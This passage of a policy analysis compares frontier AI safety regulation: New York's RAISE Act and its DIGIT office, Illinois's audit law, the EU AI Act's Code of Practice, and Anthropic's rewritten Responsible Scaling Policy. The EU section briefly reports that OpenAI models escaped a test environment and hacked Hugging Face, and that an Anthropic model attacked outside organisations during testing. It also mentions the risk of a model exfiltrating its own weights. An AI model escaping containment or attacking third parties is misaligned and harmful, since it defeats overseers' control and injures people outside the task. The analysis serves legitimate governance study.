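Lobbying probably mattered too. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the tech industry lobbied. She then agreed to sign the original text, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the next year. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (Axios, 2025) reports that she signed a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Matching California spared companies a second set of definitions and may have made New York's law a less obvious target for the federal government.

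There is a more principled case for her choice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a good argument against requiring a specific safeguard, but a weaker one against the June ban, which named no technology and would have applied equally to models built in 2025 and 2030.

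The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about March 19, 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendments until March 27. New York therefore seems to have had a ban on dangerous releases, on paper, for about a week.

By September 2026 the governor wanted a stronger law. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes her interest in emergency shutdown controls as an about-face. Edwards also writes that developers were once barred from releasing unsafe models but now need only put a warning in their safety plans. The amended text, however, requires no warning in the framework, but the report that accompanies each model must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A developer could publish an alarming summary and release the model the same day without breaking the act, if its framework allowed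 this.

### A new office in the Department of Financial Services

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, carries out the amended act. The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and may pass them to the attorney general. From January 2028 it must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the act. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportionate shares.

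Large developers must also register through a disclosure statement that lists their names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The act still contains a ban, but it is triggered by lacking a current statement. A large developer without one may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

DIGIT is still small. Its first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul announced his appointment in September 2026. The registration portal opened on November 10.

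Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University on the same day, with $55 million in funding. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its researchers may well find a framework inadequate, but the act attaches no penalty to that finding.

Only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler reports that her office had also publicised a portal for tech industry whistleblowers. The portal partly makes up for the missing whistleblower clause by giving employees somewhere to report, but it does not by itself protect their jobs.

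### Could the office add required content?

DIGIT can write rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad. The New York Law Journal (2025), however, wrote that the department could regulate developers through rulemaking, "although not with the breadth" the sponsors had hoped for.

The clause allows the office to adopt rules to implement the act's provisions "as needed" and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office.

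A rule explaining what counts as detail looks fairly safe under the first part. New York's act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while SB 53 only requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The office might require the framework to state the test and the score that triggers each threshold, or to make each promised response definite enough for an outsider to check. That would restore roughly what the bill lost between March and June 2025, and B's "consider appropriate measures" would no longer be enough.

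The second part would probably support more disclosure. For example, DIGIT might require a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model that had crossed a threshold, much as an early draft of SB 53 would have done.

But B could comply with both rules and still make a specific but weak commitment: "If a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, we will add a warning to its user guide and release it within a week." The office would have to set a required level of safety to forbid that answer, and the act does not contain one for it to implement. A developer challenging such a rule would also point out that the legislature had passed a release ban and then repealed it.

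The penalty clause supports the same conclusion. It covers the same violations as SB 53's penalty clause, and breaking a rule requiring stronger security would not clearly be one of them. A mandatory kill switch would probably also need a new statute.

DIGIT can therefore probably make developers write more clearly, but not make them promise more.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As in New York, fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for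 later ones.

The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see a first report until 2029.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair as long as it is clear what the auditor verifies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) overstates the law by describing "safety audits of frontier AI models", because the act does not require the auditor to test any model.

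### What the auditor measures against

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section sets nearly the same duties as SB 53 on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal-use risk, misleading statements and redactions.

The auditor therefore checks the developer's compliance with the statute, which in turn requires the developer to comply with its own framework. None of the requirements concerns whether the framework is good enough. The closest is a topic on reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before release, but the developer judges adequacy, and the auditor checks that it did so in the way its framework describes. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review, not an adequacy review.

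Section 17 of the act could support a wider reading of the audit clause. It lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, if that standard requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting. An auditor might infer that the Illinois audit should cover those subjects too. But the duty to report incidents is in Section 15, outside the audit clause, and even an audit of risk assessments might check only whether the developer carried them out as promised.

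The March 2025 version of New York's bill used almost identical words for its audit, but the audit would have been much more demanding because it covered a section containing the release ban and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. An auditor checking compliance with that section would have had to judge whether a release created an unreasonable risk.

The independence rules are reasonable but not especially strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety and must get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not accredit auditors. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require that documents be read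 at the developer's premises.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state receives the redacted copy too, and the act gives it no right to demand the full report.

### An honest audit of Developer B

Suppose B releases its model behind the broken filter and then hires a competent, honest auditor. The table sorts some invented examples of what the auditor might find.

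| Finding | Is it a breach the auditor can report? |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody considered any measures before the release | Yes, B broke its framework |
| B's report on the model left out the results of its risk assessment | Yes |
| B told customers that the filter was secure after learning that testers had broken it | Yes, probably as a misleading statement |
| Executives considered stronger measures for ten minutes and rejected them all | No |
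| The head of safety had no power to delay the release | Not by itself, but the report must assess internal controls |
| The framework's promises are too weak to prevent a catastrophe | No |
| The release put the public in serious danger | No |

The rule against misleading statements brings the auditor closest to examining the danger itself. If B publicly claims that its safeguards keep the risk low, the auditor can compare that claim with B's own tests. B could limit this check by saying very little about how safe its model is. It would still have to summarise its test results, but it could do so truthfully without commenting on safety.

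The auditor is free to add that the release was reckless, but the act does not require that opinion, and B, as the client, is unlikely to welcome it. The recommendations that the act requires concern how the developer can better ensure compliance, so they do not cover advice to adopt a stricter framework. B might also redact the details of the broken filter on the grounds that publishing them would endanger public safety, which might be true.

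B could be embarrassed even by an audit that finds it compliant. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and assess in detail how much authority senior staff have to carry out the rules. If the auditor wrote that B's safety staff could not delay a release, a journalist could publish that finding.

The audit is a serious check on Developer A. An outside auditor with access to A's internal files could discover that the company had skipped its promised halt, and would have to report the breach and A's rationale for it. The attorney general could then use the published report to seek a fine. In California or New York, the state might never learn of the breach unless an employee reported it. But the audit also gives A another reason to copy B's wording.

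New York's office, DIGIT, could narrow that difference by requiring definite commitments. Developers will presumably publish one framework for all three states, so Illinois auditors could then check those commitments. B could still commit to very little, but it would have to say so plainly, and an auditor would verify each year that it had followed through.

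## The European Union: criteria for what a framework must contain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce the risks those models create, even if the developers promise nothing in their own frameworks. In this respect it is closer to SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act than to the laws that replaced them. But the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code, which most of the leading developers have signed, lets each provider (the Act's word for a developer) decide this in its own framework, under stricter conditions than California's.

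### A duty to mitigate

*Article 55* of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The definition includes no death toll or damage figure, so it covers more than California's catastrophic risk. A provider of such a model must:

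- test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The duty to mitigate is a substantive mandate, because a provider could publish a framework, follow it exactly and still break the law by leaving a serious risk in place. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, the duty is a principle.

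Until a European technical standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the article's duties into ten commitments on safety and security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes this chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

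### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must complete these steps and report on them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the provider chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risks | Four risks that everyone must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks count as systemic |
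| Analyse them | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators, and an estimate of probability and severity | The tests, the evaluators, and whether the estimate is a number or a word such as "moderate" |
| Set risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins and which safeguards it calls for |
| State acceptance criteria | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
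| Decide whether to proceed | No further development, release or use unless the provider finds the risk acceptable | The finding |
| Respond to unacceptable risk | Add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding | Whether to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Secure the model | Protection against insiders and a defined class of outside attackers | Any higher goal, and substitutes for the listed measures |
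| Report | An unredacted framework and model report for the AI Office | Much of what the public sees |

The Code sets far stricter requirements than SB 53 for how models are tested. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the criminals who might misuse it would. They should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and enough time to do the work. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests.

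A provider may skip outside evaluators only if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is about as safe as an accepted reference model. Any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as that reference without having gone through the process, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

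Samwald and colleagues also define "appropriate", the word that Coglianese and Lazer found troublesome. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers accept as best, so a uniformly weak industry could lower that standard. But the framework and the tests must be at least state-of-the-art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

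The glossary has no definition of "acceptable".

### Where the provider draws its tiers

To comply with the Code, Developer B would have to replace its promise to "consider appropriate measures" with a measurable tier for biological weapons and a description of the safeguards required at each tier.

But B might write that the risk becomes unacceptable only when a model can design and release a pandemic virus unaided, and that any filter is sufficient below this level. That tier describes a capability, B could devise a test for it, and B's model has not reached it. A model that gives novices meaningful help with a weapon would then fall into a tier that B considers acceptable.

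Other commitments depend on the same choice. For instance, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to break them, but what counts as sufficient depends on how much risk the provider will accept.

B would have the most trouble with the written justification. B must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in case safeguards fail. It would therefore have to explain to the AI Office why a filter that outside testers have already broken is good enough. SB 53 does not require B to defend its thresholds to anyone.

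An analysis from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk. It argues that fixing the criteria beforehand prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when a release decision approaches. This is mostly right, but a signatory can revise its framework. It must record how and why it did so in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The Code requires a provider to approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but does not clearly apply that deadline to later revisions. A last-minute change would still be harder to get away with than under California's 30-day rule.

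Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months. The review must cover both whether they followed the framework and whether the framework is appropriate for the risks. The weakness is that signatories carry out the review themselves.

### Holding a model back

The Code's rule on proceeding resembles New York's dropped ban on dangerous releases, but it also covers development. New York's ban exempted use of a model for development, whereas a signatory to the Code must stop developing a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The signatory may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market.

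Under the Code, the provider judges the risk by its own criteria, and its finding determines whether it must stop. In New York, a court would have had the final say. Developer A would have to stop where it promised to halt, while Developer B could continue. The AI Office does not have to approve either decision before release.

### Security measures and reports to the AI Office

The security commitment is the most prescriptive part of the Code. A provider must protect its model against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also guard against insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. It must consider other attackers it expects, but the Code does not expressly require defences that could stop a hostile state.

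The listed measures are specific and include multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored weights with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) around models. A provider can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, so the list is less likely to go out of date. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

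The report on each model must include all the test results needed to understand its systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also state the conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold. A provider generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months. An official could use these details to confirm that the provider reached a conclusion and to question that conclusion.

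The public gets much less information, because signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information. California's law gives journalists and rival companies firmer rights to see a framework, but the Code gives a regulator far more information for judging it.

The Code also covers incidents that SB 53 leaves out. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Theft of the model's weights counts as such a breach, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

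### Lax tiers and companies that do not sign

If B's tiers are too lax, the AI Office could conclude that B's framework is not state-of-the-art, or that B's justification does not show the risk to be acceptable. B would then have failed to follow the Code. Even if B had followed every commitment, the Commission could argue that B had failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires, because the Code expressly states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

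This is the main way EU law binds B more tightly than SB 53 does. But the Commission would have to establish how much mitigation is enough, and the Act sets no fixed level of safety. It could use other providers' stricter tiers as evidence, much as SB 1047 would have encouraged courts to do.

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It doesn't have to adopt the Code's tiers or list of security measures, but it also has no agreed method to rely on. Christoph notes that under Commission guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta is therefore free to design its own approach, but it will probably have to do more to defend it.

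### The Commission's powers since August 2026

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that EU officials insist the Act is strong enough because it makes companies reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the Commission's main powers.

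**Evaluation.** The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to determine compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. None of the three US state laws expressly gives officials a similar power.

The Commission can request mitigation measures, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request. It can also accept specific measures that a provider offers and make them legally binding. If B had offered a stricter tier under pressure and the Commission made it binding, B could no longer rewrite that tier at will.

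Article 93 is oddly worded, though. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but does not mention Article 55. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". To request a model's withdrawal, it need only meet the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model more easily than to fix it, although a court would presumably expect good evidence in both cases.

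**Fines.** The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

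The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If B defends bad tiers with a long, technical justification, someone at the AI Office needs the time and expertise to explain why the justification is wrong.

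### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that one of its models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

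Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing the Euronews report). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

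*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the attacks hit any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings.

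A fine is unlikely to follow soon. The closest precedent Christoph cites is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### The research exemption

The companies may have a defence, because both incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On this reading, Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model. Lawyers raised the exemption in October. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, had already found that legal experts were questioning the extent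 of the EU's powers after the test escapes.

The exemption is weakest for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it, because the definition covers only research done before a model reaches the market. For an unreleased model, the Commission could cite Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A defence lawyer could reply that "development" refers to dangers built into a model that later reaches the market, or to work on a model after its release. Both readings are plausible, and no EU court has ruled on which is correct.

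The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that some internal uses of a model trigger the duties, such as processes essential to a service for customers. Purely internal use can be exempt, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company whose engineers use a powerful unreleased model as their everyday coding assistant may therefore already owe duties under Article 55. This guidance does not settle whether a company owes those duties for a model it is only testing.

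OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and lists sandboxes among its security measures. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act or failing to comply with its requests. Breaking a promise made under the Code is evidence of an infringement only if the Act applies. In California, a large developer that promises secure test environments in its framework must keep that promise whether or not the model is on sale. If the exemption covers these incidents, a publish-and-follow duty like California's could bind a company during testing when the EU's stronger duty does not.

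### Do the rules delay European releases?

The main objection to the EU's approach is that its duties cost too much and will lead companies to release models late in Europe or not at all. A signatory must pay for outside evaluators, security work and repeated reports, and officials may ask for more. The Code lets smaller companies provide less detail, but the leading developers must meet nearly all of its requirements.

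*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers the best evidence on delays. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case. They tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, mostly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Figueiredo, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, June 2026). They particularly blamed its rules on training models with personal data, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases.

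This weakens the claim that the AI Act has already kept models out of Europe, but it doesn't show that the Act will be harmless. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also didn't measure what companies spent on compliance. The recent trend is encouraging for Europeans, as GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, although companies offered some specialised models only to selected organisations. After American export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its models, GovAI suggested that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

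Later data will be harder to interpret, because the Code is meant to delay some releases. If a provider finds an unacceptable risk and spends two months fixing it, those months would count as a regulatory delay in a dataset like GovAI's, even if the delay prevented a disaster.

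## How companies have rewritten their own frameworks

A law that requires a developer to follow its published framework holds it only to the current version, and California's 30-day rule lets the developer replace that version at any time. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the strictest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That revision is the best test so far of whether such a law stops a company from lowering its own standard.

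In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund point out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now copy its changes too.

### The old promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy matched capability thresholds with packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the next package wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause. The hypothetical Developer A made roughly the same promise.

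The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the framework's versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

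Anthropic had also narrowed the policy earlier, in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only insiders compromised by a foreign state. When the company released Claude 4 Opus that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it might have abandoned a 2023 promise about the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight that change, but it linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it.

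Anthropic replaced one threshold at an awkward time. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one year. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of the work the old threshold would have required.

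### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What Anthropic recommends for every developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
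| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend the same protections to more uses and share findings with policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can stop state hackers |
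| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Show that the models will not do this |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue a list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and publish the results with outside review | Show that neither hostile states nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

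Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for basic weapons and sabotage. For deadlier weapons and automated research, it promises less than it thinks safety requires. Anthropic could therefore pass a consistency check while running a risk it considers too high.

The company weakened its promise about future, more capable models, where the old promise would have burdened it most. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

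Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it is well ahead. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The duty does not apply when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor.

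### Risk reports, goals and outside reviewers

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing the board. SB 53 keeps developers' summaries of internal-use risk confidential, so Anthropic has promised more public disclosure of this risk than the law requires.

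The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models. Its section on limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". Early results are encouraging, though Anthropic sets the goals and decides when it has met them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to develop an internal method that breaks the filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of several months of such contests.

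Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. A company could avoid the review by redacting less, which would be a fairly good outcome, since anyone could then examine the reasoning.

The reviewers' task is broader than the one Illinois will give auditors. They must publish their view of the report's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims, and recommendations for reducing risk. This is close to an adequacy check, whereas Anthropic's separate annual compliance review still covers only procedure. Williams and Freund objected that the narrow conditions would leave the company "grading its own homework". In April 2026 Anthropic partly addressed this objection by letting the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

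### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic argues that society's risk depends on every developer, not just the careful ones. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

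The argument has some force, because a pause at Anthropic protects few people if a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. But a pause would not make the rival's model more dangerous. The harm would come indirectly, through lost research and influence. That harm is very hard to measure, and a company has an interest in believing it is real.

Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments were adequate, which would be a substantive regulatory mandate. Williams and Freund complained that the company's lobbying had not caught up with its own reasoning. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53's disclosure-based approach, but by June 2026 it was asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants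 governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

### Critics and defenders

Gallagher gives the critics' view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treating the rewrite as a predictable failure of self-regulation. The article draws on work by The Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later gave roughly the same explanation, telling TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

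Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later defended it cautiously. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and eventually used the exit, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause.

They accept that something valuable was lost, because releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, but publishing a report that admits a high risk will not have the same effect. They also report that some people trust Anthropic less because the company had let them think the promise was firmer than it was.

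The best argument for the rewrite comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led it. He described enormous pressure under Anthropic's old policy to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have halted the company's work. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But any developer with such a policy would face it, and a law enforcing the old promise would have increased it. A strict rule about what to do at a threshold requires someone other than the developer to judge whether a model has reached it.

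### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had given up its general commitment to such pauses nine months earlier, but had since clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

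Anthropic's voluntary pause is evidence against the most cynical reading of its February rewrite. It also suggests that the old promise may have mattered less than its defenders believed, since the company held models back without it. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, unless one of its two remaining duties to delay applies.

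Public criticism may have contributed to the pause. Less than two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark had attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, from the same week, that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy may also have influenced the decision. Amodei's essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

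### Clauses about competitors

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger is real and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

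The last condition should prevent an endless spiral, because a company that stays above its rival gives that rival no reason to go lower. But one reckless release could still let every careful developer with such a clause drop to just above the reckless developer's level. The developer using the clause also makes all these judgments itself.

A clause like this matters legally if it appears in the framework that a statute covers, because a developer that used it would still be following its framework and would not need to revise it or justify a revision. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold has a similar effect, because Meta's model may no longer meet it once a rival releases a comparable model.

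Competitor clauses can also raise standards. Under version 3.0, if a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though it does not promise to delay a release while it catches up. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this clause.

### How little a framework could contain

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues published scores for companies' written commitments, broken down by type. Anthropic scored highest and the AI company Cohere lowest.

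| Type of commitment | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
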